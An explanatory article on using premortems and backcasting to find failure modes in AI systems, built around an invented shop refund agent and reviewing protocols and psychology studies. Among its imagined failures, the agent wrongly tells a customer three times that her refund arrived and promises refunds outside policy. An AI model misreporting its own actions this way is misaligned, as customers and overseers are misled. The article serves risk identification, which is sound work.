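# Premortems and backcasting as ways for development teams to find AI failure modes

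## What are premortems and backcasting, and what is an AI failure mode?

A premortem is a planning exercise in which a team assumes that its project has already failed and lists the reasons. Backcasting is a planning method in which people describe a future they want and work backwards to identify what must happen first. The premortem comes from a psychologist's work with project teams, and backcasting comes from energy policy. A team that builds an AI system can use either one before launch to look for failure modes. A failure mode is a specific way in which a system, or the work of building and running it, can go wrong.

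Both methods are forms of elicitation, which means using a set procedure to draw out what people know or believe. Someone decides beforehand what to ask, whom to ask and in what order, whereas in an ordinary meeting people mention whatever occurs to them. *Taxonomy-Based Risk Identification* (Carr, Konda and colleagues, 1993) documents an early version for software projects, developed by the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. According to course notes from the University of Houston-Clear Lake, an interviewer identifies risks by asking one or more people a set of questions grouped by the parts of a development project. Premortems and backcasting replace this long questionnaire with one question about an imagined future.

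The rest of risk management depends on identifying risks, because a team cannot rank or reduce a risk that nobody has listed. i2Insights' *Looking in the right places to identify “unknown unknowns” in projects* (2019) points out that project managers have many formal techniques for handling risk, and that all of them begin with this step.

### How a known weakness can miss the plan

Writers on project risk use the phrase "unknown unknowns" for uncertainties that a project team has not recognised. The phrase obscures a common case, in which somebody on the team knows about a weakness but the plan does not account for it. Gary Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), an article in the *Harvard Business Review*, gives several examples of this.

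People sometimes don't mention a risk because nobody asks about it. Klein describes a research project whose team held a 90-minute kickoff meeting in which no one mentioned a time constraint. During the premortem, a senior executive suggested that the project had failed because the team had too little time to prepare a business case before an upcoming corporate review of new products. The project manager quickly changed the plan to fit the review. The executive may have had no occasion to bring up the deadline at the kickoff meeting; nothing in Klein's account suggests an attempt to hide it.

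People also keep quiet because speaking up is awkward. Klein writes that one reason so many projects fail is that too many people are reluctant to voice their reservations while the plan can still be changed. According to The Open University's *The pre-mortem mindset*, doubts can feel disloyal once a project has gathered momentum, and a team may take early progress as proof that its assumptions are right. In a premortem at one very large company, an executive suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest waned when the chief executive retired, a risk that would be too awkward to include in an ordinary project plan.

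A weakness can also go unnoticed or unsolved because the knowledge a team needs is split between people. Klein's example is a project to give military air-campaign planners new computer algorithms. A team member who had said nothing in a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the premortem that one algorithm would not easily fit on certain laptops used in the field, so the software would take hours when users needed quick results. The algorithm's developers had already written a powerful shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. Because of that reluctance, divided knowledge does not fully explain this case.

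The inventor of the method chose these stories, and he reports a final outcome for only one of them, the algorithm project, which succeeded. The stories show that such gaps occur, but not how often, or whether another meeting without a premortem would have closed them. They also suggest that different problems require different ways of getting people to speak up. A direct question is enough to bring out the forgotten deadline. The person who made the remark about the chief executive needed some protection, and the laptop problem required a setting in which people with different jobs heard each other's worries.

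### Cause, failure mode and effect

In an invented example, an online shop builds an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. The agent answers customers' messages, reads their accounts and can issue refunds, but a staff member must approve any refund over $200.

Suppose the engineer who wrote the refund software knows that it checks each refund against the $200 limit separately and keeps no running total, and the head of customer support knows that unhappy customers often write three or four times about the same order. Neither fact worries the person who knows it. Together, they mean the agent could refund $150 twice on the same order without breaking its limit.

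To describe a failure properly, a team needs to distinguish its mode, cause and effect. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines a failure as a loss of the ability to perform as required. A failure mode is the way the failure happens; Electropedia's examples include a valve that does not open and software timeout logic that times out too early. A cause is the set of circumstances that leads to the failure (Electropedia, *failure cause*, 2024). An effect is the consequence of a failure mode for the operation, function or status of a product or service, according to the glossary of the engineering-software company PTC.

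In the shop, then:

- the cause is that the refund software keeps no running total for an order;
- the failure mode is that the agent refunds the same order more than once;
- the effect is that the shop pays out more than the customer paid.

The distinction is useful in practice because one failure mode can have several causes. The agent might also repeat a refund because the model misreads the account history, or because two copies of the agent answer two messages at the same moment. Adding a running total may remove one cause and leave the others in place. The distinction also helps when three people in a meeting write "fraud losses", "no running total" and "double refunds" on three cards. They may believe they have found three problems, when they have named the effect, cause and failure mode of the same problem.

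Some definitions are less strict. PTC's entry for "failure mode" includes the type of defect, the consequence of the failure and how someone observes it, so all three cards would count as failure modes. The narrower definition is better for comparing methods by counting what they find.

The words "as required" are harder to apply to an AI agent than to a valve, because everyone agrees that the valve should open. A customer whose parcel came late and whose goods turned out to be broken may well deserve two refunds on one order. If the shop has never written down when a second refund is right, nobody can say for certain whether the agent has failed. Finding failure modes in such a system therefore partly means working out what people require of it.

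### Where AI failure modes arise

An AI system can fail in places other than the model. Likewise, in the electrotechnical vocabulary, the cause of an equipment failure can originate in specification, design, manufacture, installation, operation or maintenance, and a human action or omission can produce its own failure mode. A workable division for AI systems has five places, which the table illustrates with more invented failures of the refund agent.

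| Where it arises | Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | The agent promises a refund that the shop's rules do not allow | The written policy does not cover the case, and the model generates a plausible rule | Customers demand what the agent promised |
| Use by people | Staff approve refunds above $200 without reading the case | The agent's summaries have been right for weeks and the queue is long | Unjustified large refunds go through |
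| Deployment and permissions | The agent opens the account of the wrong customer | The team gave it the same access as a support employee | One customer learns another's address |
| Testing | The tests miss errors that occur in long, angry complaints | The developers wrote short, polite test messages | Customers meet the errors first |
| The organisation | Nobody reads the weekly refund report | The person responsible moved to another team | Losses continue for months |

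The categories overlap. The double refund belongs mainly under deployment and permissions, because the refund software allows it, but a model that took proper account of earlier refunds would rarely trigger it. Failures in testing and in the organisation differ from the rest because they do harm by letting other failures continue. For example, a refund report that nobody reads costs the shop nothing on a day when the agent makes no mistakes.

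Sorting failures in this way helps a team check where it has looked. Developers who work mainly on the model may fill the first row of such a table and leave the last one empty. Klein's published examples, by contrast, mostly concern the organisation or its surroundings. A chief executive retires, a government agency revises its policies and weakens the business case, and a corporate review comes too soon. The remaining example concerns deployment, where an algorithm does not fit the laptops used in the field. The software does not give a wrong answer in any of these cases. Klein picked a handful of cases for a business magazine, so they are weak evidence of what premortems usually find, but they do show that the exercise can identify problems beyond the technology.

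### The premortem

In a premortem, the leader tells a team already familiar with the plan that the project has failed spectacularly. The members write down reasons for the failure separately before sharing them. Klein describes the exercise as the hypothetical opposite of a medical postmortem, which comes too late to help the patient. A premortem comes at the start, when the team can still change the project. Team members accept that the project has failed and say what did go wrong, rather than what might go wrong, as they would in an ordinary critique. *The Pre‐Mortem*, a National Weather Service handout on the exercise, illustrates this with a crystal ball that shows a complete disaster but not why it happened.

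Klein, a research psychologist, based the premortem on what he calls prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened. He took the idea from a 1989 study by the psychologists Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. The premortem is older than his 2007 article, though people often date it to then. The weather service's handout draws on his book *The Power of Intuition*, which it dates to 2003. McDermott (2023), writing for the American research organisation MITRE, dates the invention to more than 30 years before 2023, which would mean the early 1990s at the latest.

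### Backcasting

In backcasting, people start from a future they want and work out what would have to happen, and in what order, to get there from the present. *Back to the Future* (Damsø, Christensen and Kjær, 2014) traces the name to John B. Robinson's article *Energy backcasting* (1982), which proposed setting policy goals first and then determining how to meet them. Robinson credited the American energy analyst Amory Lovins, who had used a similar approach in the 1970s to study "soft energy paths", plans that relied on efficiency and renewable sources. *Integrated Backcasting* (Wilson, Tansey and Leroy) places those studies in the aftermath of the decade's oil shocks. In them, analysts took a future that experts considered desirable and examined whether it was feasible.

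This made backcasting a deliberate alternative to forecasting. A forecast describes what will probably happen, and an exploratory scenario describes what could happen. Backcasting is used to work out how to reach a chosen target, whether or not the target is likely. The method later spread to sustainability research and, in the 1990s, to company strategy and work with stakeholders. More recently, *Thought Experiments in Design Fiction for Visualization* (Panda, 2024) uses it as a thought-experiment tool for research on data visualisation, and describes it as working back from a desired outcome to the conditions and actions it needs.

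A Danish study gives an example of such a condition. Damsø and colleagues started from the goal that the Region of Zealand would run entirely on its own renewable energy by 2050. Without new measures, they expected the region's energy demand to rise from 96 petajoules in 2008 to 187 in 2050. The local renewable sources that they could quantify came to 129 petajoules. On those figures, the region can't reach the goal unless it uses energy far more efficiently, which the researchers estimated could bring demand down to 75 petajoules. They found this weak point by comparing what the goal needed with what the region would have, without having to imagine a disaster.

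### Two starting points

In a premortem, a team assumes that its project has failed and looks for causes, while in backcasting it assumes success and works out what that required. For the refund agent, a premortem might start six months after launch, on the day the shop switches the agent off. Someone may suggest that customers discovered they could get a second refund by complaining again. Backcasting might start a year after launch, with an agent whose every refund is one that an experienced employee would have made. The team may decide that this required a written rule for second refunds and a person who checks a sample of the agent's decisions each week. If the shop lacks either, the missing requirement points to a failure mode.

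A cause identified in a premortem needs only to be enough to make the project fail, perhaps together with other causes, and a project can fail in many ways. A requirement identified in backcasting is necessary for success, at least on the route the team has in mind. Neither method gives probabilities. Because the team has assumed the outcome, neither a vivid explanation of a failure nor a convincing path to success is evidence that events are likely to happen that way.

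In practice, premortems and backcasting overlap more than their definitions suggest. Some people who use backcasting start from a future they want to avoid, so they ask a question similar to the one a team asks in a premortem. The remaining differences are mostly that backcasting covers a longer time span, which runs to decades in energy studies, and that its users usually trace the path back in stages instead of collecting separate reasons.

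## How does a development team run a premortem?

In Klein's 2007 version, everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the imagined failure. The project manager reads out one reason, then each person in turn reads a different one, until every reason is on a shared list. After the session, the project manager reviews the list alone and looks for ways to strengthen the plan. Later adaptations have mostly kept this order and added steps at the end in which the whole team groups the reasons, works out responses and decides who will carry them out.

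### Two documented protocols

Two accounts describe the procedure in enough detail for another team to copy it. In *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System*, Bettin, Steelman and colleagues describe how their six-person team at Michigan Technological University ran a premortem in 2022. They were designing a service that lends tablets through rural libraries to people with almost no computer experience and connects them by video to a human tutor. The software developers and human-factors researchers had been worrying about different parts of the system and wanted one discussion that covered both sets of concerns.

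The other account comes from the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility of the US Department of Energy. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 position paper from EFCOG, an association of the department's contractors, describes the procedure that project teams at the site had followed for almost eight years.

| | Michigan Tech | Savannah River |
|---|---|---|
| People | The whole team of six, with a facilitator from outside it | Project staff from each function, plus "wild card" outsiders |
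| Declared failure | The team has built the system, and it has failed catastrophically | The project is late and far over budget, lawsuits are flying and people have lost their jobs |
| Silent writing | Two minutes | Up to 20 minutes |
| Sharing | One reason each in turn, with a show of hands for each | One risk each in turn |
| Responses | Two minutes alone, then in turn | The whole team aloud |
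| Ranking | No separate vote | Three votes per person, if the team needs a quick ranking |
| Output | Lists of failures and solutions, with the new ideas marked | First entries for the risk register, the project's running list of risks |
| Time | About 1.5 hours for two premortems | About three hours for one |

The Michigan team ran one premortem on the tutoring session, where it identified 17 failures and 15 solutions, and another on borrowing and returning the tablet, where it identified 13 failures and 18 solutions. The members judged that 15 of the 33 solutions were new to all of them. They give no such count for the failures, so their paper shows that a short session can produce many fixes but gives less evidence about whether it uncovered unknown problems. The facilitator, who researches premortems, is also one of the paper's authors.

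Other teams have reported lists of similar length. According to *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (2023), ten teams with 68 members in total found an average of 17.8 reasons for failure, while the Savannah River sessions averaged 32 risks. A bigger group with more time to write will probably produce a longer list, regardless of the quality of the items.

### From the briefing to a shared list

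A premortem can find only the problems that somebody in the room knows about or can work out, so the choice of participants matters. Savannah River draws participants from more than a dozen functions, from design and estimating to operations and nuclear safety. Its wild cards are people with broad experience and no direct connection to the project team, who usually challenge what the team takes for granted. In the Michigan case, the team realised during the exercise that it had worked only with librarians who were already enthusiastic about the tutoring programme, and that other librarians might describe the tablet as difficult or give out wrong information. The team noticed this without outside help, but a librarian who had never heard of the programme might have pointed it out sooner.

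The briefing gives everyone the same plan to criticise. EFCOG recommends that a senior member of the project, such as the project manager, give the briefing and that it cover the first period of operation as well as construction. Otherwise the team may overlook a problem that would cripple daily use but that the design could still prevent. For an AI agent, the briefing would have to cover what the agent can read, what it can do without permission and who checks its work.

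Asking "any questions?" after a briefing isn't enough, because people can have doubts and not voice them. McDermott recalls a class in 2022 in which Klein handed out the workshop's agenda, gave people time to read it and asked for comments, but nobody spoke. When he then asked who had silently questioned the agenda, hands went up all over the room, including hers. She had thought the order of events was odd but assumed he had a reason.

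The leader states the failure as a fact. At Savannah River, the facilitator describes a project so disastrous that its members would avoid each other's eyes in the street. Bettin and colleagues say that this saves a team from arguing about how likely failure is, and EFCOG says that it lets people name risks with less guilt. Psychologists have run experiments on whether it also helps people think of more causes.

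Everyone then writes alone, in silence. This prevents the most talkative people from setting the subject and lets people write down awkward reasons before hearing what colleagues think. McDermott suggests two minutes for this, the National Weather Service handout gives three, and Savannah River allows up to 20. None of these sources compares different lengths. Two minutes may be enough to collect worries that people already have, but tracing how one part of a plan affects another surely takes longer. Savannah River sensibly recommends moving on when fewer than a fifth of the people are writing at any one time.

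Having each person read out one reason at a time stops the first speaker from using up everybody else's ideas. In a case described in McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters*, the project leader went first to show that the meeting was about honest disclosure. That may encourage people, but it also shows them which kind of reason the leader finds acceptable. The same team stopped after three rounds, so a fourth item on anyone's list would have gone unread. Klein's rule of continuing until every list is empty is safer, because he asks people to write down especially the things they would normally hold back for fear of being impolitic, and they seem likely to read those out last.

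McDermott accepts only new answers, to keep the meeting moving. The Michigan team also asked for a show of hands after each reason, which took a little longer but recorded how many people had thought of it. A high count shows that a worry is common in the team, but doesn't measure how likely it is to come true.

### From the list to the plan

Grouping removes duplicates and brings together cards that describe the same problem in different words, such as "double refunds" and "no running total" for the refund agent.

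In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) sorted failures in records of coding agents' work by instructing a language model to put two incidents in the same failure mode if the same specific mechanism would detect or prevent both. A team can apply the same test to its cards. A running total for each order would deal with both cards, so they belong together. A third card might read "two copies of the agent paid the same refund at the same moment". A running total could miss that, because both copies might read the total before either had updated it. Under the test, this is a separate failure mode, whereas under the engineering definition it is another cause of the same one, the double refund. A team can plan its work with either rule, but it has to choose one before it compares the length of its list with anyone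 else's.

After grouping the reasons, the team looks for responses. The Michigan team's ideas included a spare charger with instructions, a checklist for librarians and a message telling users that an outage is temporary and not their fault. For causes outside the team's control, *Beyond Surviving*, the Developer Success Lab's premortem guide for engineering teams adopting AI coding tools, suggests asking how to manage the effects. Its example is new graduates who used AI to get through their training courses. A company can't change the courses, but it can add a live coding exercise to its job interviews.

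Many of the mitigations a team first suggests are too vague to carry out. Li and colleagues count a mitigation as concrete only if it names a particular check or gate, two engineers would build much the same thing from its description, and evidence could show whether anyone had applied it. "Be more careful with refunds" meets none of these conditions, while "The refund software rejects any payment that would take an order's refunds above its price" meets all three.

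A long list also needs to be prioritized. At Savannah River, each person can put three sticky notes on the risks that worry them most. Klein's current training course, ShadowBox's *The Power of Pre-mortems*, includes a variant for this called Racking & Stacking. Voting is quick, but it works badly for a problem that only one person understands, so it is better for deciding what to discuss first than for deciding what to remove from the list. In Klein's military project, the one person who raised the laptop problem might have won only his own vote.

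Each response then needs an owner, or nobody may work on it after the meeting. The Developer Success Lab's guide asks each participant to choose one personal action and the group to choose two or three more. Before they leave, they decide where to record the actions, who is responsible for them and when to meet again. The weather service's handout recommends dealing with the two or three worst items first, meeting again about the rest and reviewing the list every three or four months so that people recognise early signs of trouble. *When Leadership Blocks Your Pre-Mortem*, an article on Scrum.org for software teams, has the team identify those signs during the session.

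### How the declared failure steers the answers

The wording of the prompt also determines which failures the team can list. In McKinsey Quarterly's case, a technology company was designing an analytics system for an aviation programme, and the leader told the team that it was six months later and the project had flopped. The biggest problems the team listed were organisational and cultural, such as getting senior managers to sign off and persuading people to learn a new system. The Michigan team, which assumed that it had already built the system, listed flat batteries, a video service that was down, tutors who did not log on and a tablet crushed in the library's returns box. Because the prompt assumed a finished system, nobody listed running out of money before it was ready.

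These were different teams with different systems, and the Michigan team had also divided its premortems by stage of use, so the results can't be attributed to the wording alone. *Farsight* (2024) provides some more direct evidence that prompts change what people look for. In that study, 42 people tried to imagine how AI features might cause harm, before and after using a tool that prompted them. Beforehand, most focused on the feature's technical limits and the ways it could break. The tool led them to consider how people would use the feature.

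The shop in the running example could use either of these prompts:

> It is six months after launch. The refund agent project has failed, and we have switched the agent off for good. Write down every reason why.

> It is six months after launch. The refund agent has harmed a customer, and her story is in the newspaper. Write down what the agent did and what allowed it to happen.

The prompt about the project might bring out these reasons:

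- The engineer who connected the agent to the payment system left in the second month, and nobody else understood the connection.
- Running the model cost more than the shop saved in support hours.
- Support staff expected to lose their jobs to the agent, so they stopped reporting its mistakes.
- At the end of the year, the accountants could not find out why the agent had made half of its refunds.

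The prompt about the customer might bring out these:

- The agent told her that she could keep using a swollen battery while she waited for a replacement.
- It gave her new address to her former husband, who knew an old order number.
- It took her complaint for spam because her English was poor, and closed it.
- It paid her refund to a card she had cancelled, then told her three times that she had received the money.

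Staffing and cost appear only under the project prompt, and someone thinking about why a project gets cancelled would probably not have thought of the swollen battery. The division is not perfect, since the accountants' complaint is about how the agent works. A team that cares about both kinds of failure can use both prompts in turn, with a separate period of silent writing for each.

A prompt can also be too specific. Christina Wodtke's *The Premortem* describes her product management class at Stanford, where she gives students a complete disaster to explain. In one exercise, an AI tutoring app has leaked the records of 10,000 students. In another, a petition blaming a fitness app for eating disorders has 50,000 signatures. Such exercises help a team trace the causes of a harm it already fears, but they do little to help it find other harms, because everyone is explaining the same event.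 Wodtke makes up for this by having students go through technical, market, ethical and regulatory failures in turn. In her experience, most teams consider only technical failures, and perhaps market ones, until it is too late.

MITRE's *Premortem Canvas* (2018), a worksheet of questions, helps teams that do not yet agree on what would count as failure. The team first describes the bad outcome in vivid detail, answering questions such as who is glad that the project failed, and only then asks what caused it. At the end, the team compares the imagined failure with its current goals and discusses whether meeting them would have prevented it. This could quickly expose a gap in the goals for the refund agent. If the shop's only goal is to answer every message within a minute, the agent could meet that goal on the same day it gives the advice about the battery.

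### Turning a reason into something the team can test

A reason on a card is usually a short story in which cause, failure mode and effect run together. The team has to separate them before anyone can check whether the story could come true. It helps to describe what the system does and leave out guesses about what it understands. Li and colleagues give the example of writing that an agent "modified the wrong file" instead of that it failed to understand the task. Two of the shop's reasons might end up like this:

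| | The swollen battery | The unexplained refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The agent's instructions cover refunds and replacements but not dangerous products | The log stores the amount of each refund but not the rule or the messages behind it |
| Failure mode | The agent answers a report of a dangerous product without passing it to an employee | The agent issues refunds without leaving a record of the reason |
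| Effect | A customer keeps using the battery and burns her hand | The accountants cannot check the refunds, and the shop switches the agent off |
| Early sign | Messages that mention smoke, heat or swelling and that no employee has opened | Staff who check a weekly sample cannot explain a refund within five minutes |
| Test | Send 40 differently worded reports of dangerous products; every one must reach an employee | Give an accountant who did not help build the agent the log of 30 trial refunds; she must be able to explain each one |
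| Owner | The head of customer support | The engineer who maintains the refund software |

The row for the test matters most because both failures are still imaginary at this stage. Li and colleagues tell their language model to report a failure mode only if it can quote something in the record that shows it. Before the system has run, a premortem has no such record to quote, but a test can produce one. If the agent fails to pass three of the 40 reports to an employee, the team has found a real failure mode. If all 40 reach an employee, the agent may still fail in use, since customers will describe dangerous products in ways that the testers did not think of.

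The table also helps with cards that say "we didn't test enough", which name a missing safeguard but not what it would have caught. The facilitator can ask what the extra test would have found and put the answer in the row for the failure mode.

### When to hold it

A plan is easy to change before the team commits to building the system. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) recommend running premortems before development of the model and the systems around it begins. They suggest asking, among other questions, whether the problem needs AI at all and what the people involved absolutely cannot allow the system to do. EFCOG says people feel less guilty about raising risks early, when doing so is less likely to sound like criticism of a colleague or department.

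A premortem held early tends to produce vague failures. One on the Michigan team's list is "App doesn't work", which gives an engineer nothing specific to fix. EFCOG advises waiting until the team knows the project well but has not yet committed to steps it can't undo. An early list of failures can also make any plan look worse than doing nothing. ShadowBox teaches a variant called the Double-Barreled approach, which weighs the risks of a plan against the risks of inaction.

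Shortly before launch, the team has a working agent, a list of its permissions and some test results, so the reasons it gives for failure can be much more exact. But by then, fixing a problem may mean rebuilding something or missing a date promised to customers. Wodtke holds her sessions after students have built prototypes and before they pitch them to pretend investors, when she finds them convinced that their ideas are brilliant. A company that waits this long needs to leave enough time before the launch to run the tests the premortem suggests. It also needs someone in the room with the authority to delay the launch. Without that person, the team can add monitoring or tighter limits, but it can't act on a reason that calls for more time.

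AI systems can change a great deal after launch, which gives teams another occasion for a premortem. The shop's supplier may replace the model, or the shop may raise the agent's limit from $200 to $500 or allow it to change delivery addresses. The old list then describes a system that no longer exists, and a review every three or four months could come too late. A short premortem can cover just the change: "A month ago we let the agent change delivery addresses, and today we withdrew that permission. Why?" The best time is after someone proposes the change and before it takes effect, because customers are harmed by any problem the team finds later.

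Repeated sessions take time, and people may begin to copy their answers from the previous list. The Michigan team's two premortems took about nine hours of work in total across its six members. A dozen people following the Savannah River protocol would need about 36 hours. McDermott says a premortem can take less than half an hour. For six people, that is less than three hours of work, which is easier to justify for each new permission.

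## Why would assuming failure bring out more causes?

A team leader could simply ask what might go wrong, and the team could still write in silence, read out its worries in turn and vote on them. Advocates of the premortem believe that pretending the project has already failed helps in itself. They offer two explanations, one about how people think about causes and the other about what colleagues dare to say to each other.

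### A different question, or permission to speak

According to the cognitive explanation, treating an outcome as certain changes the question from whether it will happen to why it did. If the shop's manager asks whether the refund agent might fail, people can answer "probably not" and stop thinking. If she says that the agent has failed, that answer no longer makes sense, and they have to look for an explanation.

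*Creativity in Strategic Planning* (Rollier and Turner, 1992) describes several older theories of this kind. Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, who studied decision-making, argued that thinking forwards differs fundamentally from thinking backwards. People predict by selecting data, weighing variables and arriving at an outcome, but they explain by looking for patterns, linking events that seemed unconnected and testing possible chains of causes. The organisational theorist Karl Weick speculated that a future event seems more sensible once people treat it as past, because they can picture at least one way it came about. Some of the steps will probably resemble things they have done before, which brings real experience to mind.

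The social explanation is that a premortem makes it easier to speak up about a plan's weaknesses. Normally, someone who points out a weakness is criticising the plan and, by implication, its author. In a premortem, the leader has already declared the plan a failure, so giving a reason helps with the task. Klein uses both explanations in his article, but his best example supports the social one. The developers' shortcut in his military project already existed, so the exercise can't have helped them think of it, but it may have helped them mention it.

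A premortem may reward criticism as well as permit it. Klein says that people feel valued when they describe a weakness nobody else has mentioned. McDermott, who was a new graduate when Klein led her first premortem, remembers that it got everyone talking. She also felt pressure to say something insightful to show that she belonged in the room. Such pressure can lengthen the list of reasons, but some of the extra ones may be clever-sounding reasons that nobody really believes.

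Which explanation is right matters to a development team. If assuming failure changes how people think, an engineer can benefit from doing it alone, and the list should include causes nobody had considered. If it mainly gives people permission to voice concerns, most of the extra causes will be worries they already had, and an anonymous form might collect them just as well.

### The 30% figure

Klein cites only one study, published by Mitchell and colleagues in 1989. He writes that it found prospective hindsight raises people's ability to "correctly identify" reasons for future outcomes by 30%. Many readers would take this to mean that teams find 30% more of the real risks when they run a premortem.

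The economist Jason Collins describes the study differently in a web chapter titled *The Premortem*, like Wodtke's article. He says people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were good.

Klein and Collins both describe other people's work, but Collins's version is more plausible. To mark a reason as correct, a researcher has to know why the event happened, and an imagined event has no real cause to compare the answer with. The study's other reported results also concern the length and type of explanations. People gave longer explanations and relied more on specific episodes when an event was certain.

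The word "correctly" matters because a longer list of reasons doesn't necessarily contain more real problems. Suppose an ordinary discussion of the refund agent produces ten reasons, four of which describe real problems. A list with 30% more reasons would have thirteen. The team would know about seven real problems if all three additions were real, but still only four if they were all false alarms, which it would also have to investigate. The 1989 result, as Collins reports it, is compatible with either case.

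The premortem statement "the project has failed" both places the failure in the past and makes it certain. Mitchell and colleagues also studied these two features separately, and found that certainty influenced people's explanations more than whether the event lay in the past or the future. If that holds for project teams, the leader's refusal to discuss whether the project will fail matters more than the imaginary date and the crystal ball. Saying "This project is going to fail; explain why" should work almost as well as saying it has already failed.

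The finding about specific episodes is also useful because a team can turn an episode into a test or a precaution more easily than it can a general condition. "The engineer who connected the payment system left in the second month" is an episode, while "we are short of staff" is a general condition. The extra detail doesn't make the episode more likely to happen, though.

### Does looking back help by itself?

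Some other experiments suggest a bigger role for the past tense. Rollier and Turner describe one from 1973 in which Bavelas told some people that a professor "will take" a six-week trip to Europe and told others that he "took" one. Everyone wrote an itinerary, and those given the past-tense version wrote longer, more detailed and more sensible ones. Since both versions state that the trip takes place, the tense seems to have had an effect of its own. But a planned trip can still fall through, so the future version may have left a little more doubt.

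Rollier and Turner then tried a more realistic task. Their 64 participants averaged about 20 years of business experience. Most were managers and professionals at a large information-processing company, and the rest were business-school teachers who consulted for it. Each participant did two planning tasks of about an hour in their own office. They read about a small software or disk-drive company, studied three scenarios for its industry and wrote a plan as its head of strategy. In one task, the scenarios described the future. In the other, participants imagined that six years had passed, read the scenarios in the past tense and reconstructed the strategies that had made the company successful.

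They wrote an average of 15.0 planning statements when looking back and 13.5 when looking forward. This 11% gain was much smaller than the 30% in the 1989 study. Two retired planning executives then rated every plan on 18 questions about how comprehensive, credible and consistent it was. Their ratings of the two kinds of plan did not differ significantly on any question. The executives agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.35, so their ratings could have missed a modest improvement.

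The backward-looking plans earned more points in total when the executives scored each statement separately, but a plan with more statements gets more points. The average score per statement did not differ, and the number of statements definite enough to carry out didn't either. Rollier and Turner nevertheless wrote in their abstract that the backward-looking plans "were rated higher overall". This confuses quantity with quality, a mistake similar to the one in Klein's sentence.

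They also looked for people who had benefited more than others. The half of the participants who used the past tense most received better ratings on several questions when they looked back. Rollier and Turner suggest that these people had stronger imaginations, but they may simply have been better planners. The researchers grouped them afterwards by what they had written, and the same half had also scored higher on the forward-looking task.

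The premise did not help participants list more conditions for the company to monitor. They listed about as many looking back (2.5) as looking forward (2.6). Rollier and Turner think that asking what to monitor turned people's attention back to the future, which undid the effect of looking back. A premortem team may have the same difficulty with early signs of trouble, which is a reason to ask for them separately, after the team has listed the causes.

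This experiment supports a cognitive explanation because the participants worked individually on plans for companies that weren't their own. They had no colleagues to offend, so permission to speak can't explain the longer lists. The researchers changed tense and certainty at once, so the experiment doesn't show which was responsible. It also concerned success rather than failure. Rollier and Turner suggested asking planners of large systems to imagine that a finished system had failed. They expected this to produce more ideas about possible problems but didn't test it.

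Forward-looking lists may be shorter partly because people picture future events as more typical than past ones. In *Prototypical prospection*, Kane, Van Boven and McGraw (2012) asked 73 people to describe either three past pizza orders or three future ones. People who described future orders rated their descriptions as more alike (6.6 on a nine-point scale, against 5.4 for past orders) and closer to a typical pizza order. The results were similar when 56 students imagined or remembered meeting homeless people. If engineers picture the future in this way, they may think of the typical failed project, late and over budget, and miss the particular way in which theirs could fail.

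A premortem doesn't necessarily cure this. Kane and colleagues' explanation is that people who look back are constrained by what they remember actually happening. A team that invents a past failure has no such facts and may fill the invented past with the same stock disasters, such as the lawsuits and lost jobs in the Savannah River briefing. Reading reports of real incidents before the silent writing might therefore help more than switching to the past tense. Research on time estimates, which Kane and colleagues review, offers some support. People's predictions become more realistic when they consider how long earlier tasks took and how those tasks resemble the new one.

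The time frame can also affect which causes people name. *Temporal Perspective and Attributions* (1992) asked participants to imagine themselves or someone else succeeding or failing in the past, present or future, and measured their use of eight kinds of cause. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether distance in time leads people to blame the person or the situation. This study concluded that distance in time instead affects how stable the named causes are. For example, "the model is bad at arithmetic" is a stable cause, while "the supplier updated the model that week" is a temporary one. A premortem list may therefore contain different kinds of causes from an ordinary list, which counting the reasons wouldn't show.

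### What hindsight experiments can add

The phrase "prospective hindsight" suggests a connection with hindsight bias, people's tendency to believe after an event that they knew it all along. *Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review article, describes the bias as an inability to recapture earlier uncertainty. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people historical, political and clinical cases. Those who had learned how a case ended judged that ending more probable than did people who considered it as one of several possibilities. A premortem leader seems to use this bias on purpose, announcing that the project has failed so that people explain the failure instead of wondering whether it will happen.

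FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiment, with mixed results. Chen and colleagues reproduced the effect in 2021 with 890 participants. Its average size was 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider medium. Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025 did not reproduce it. This count is a poor basis for rejecting the effect, because it doesn't account for the size and quality of each study. The review also refers to more than 800 papers on hindsight bias, so Fischhoff's experiment is not the only evidence for it.

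The replications are only indirect evidence about premortems. Fischhoff's participants estimated probabilities, and he didn't test how many causes they could list. They also believed the ending they read, whereas a premortem team knows that the leader made up the failure. People might well list more causes for a declared failure even if hindsight bias turned out to be weaker than psychologists have thought. A strong hindsight bias would show only that a known ending feels more likely, not whether the causes a team lists are real.

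### How to separate the explanations

Both explanations could be partly right. To find out how much each contributes, an experimenter would have to vary the premise and the social setting independently. Half the participants would hear that the project might fail, and half that it has failed. Within each half, some would read their reasons aloud to whoever wrote the plan, and others would submit them anonymously. The main comparison is how many more reasons people give under "has failed" than under "might fail" in each setting. Anonymous lists may be longer under both premises, but that would show only that people hold back in meetings.

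| What to measure | If the effect is cognitive | If the effect is social |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from "has failed" when people answer alone or anonymously | About as large as in an open meeting | Much smaller |
| Gain among outsiders with no tie to the plan or its author | About as large as within the team | Much smaller |
| Origin of the extra reasons | People think of them during the exercise | People had them in mind already |

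People may still protect their reputation when they do a premortem alone. *Problems with Premortems*, a 2021 research poster, reports that individuals doing a premortem tend to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck. Other researchers have compared individual and group premortems, but they measured the effect on confidence in a plan, not the number of causes people found.

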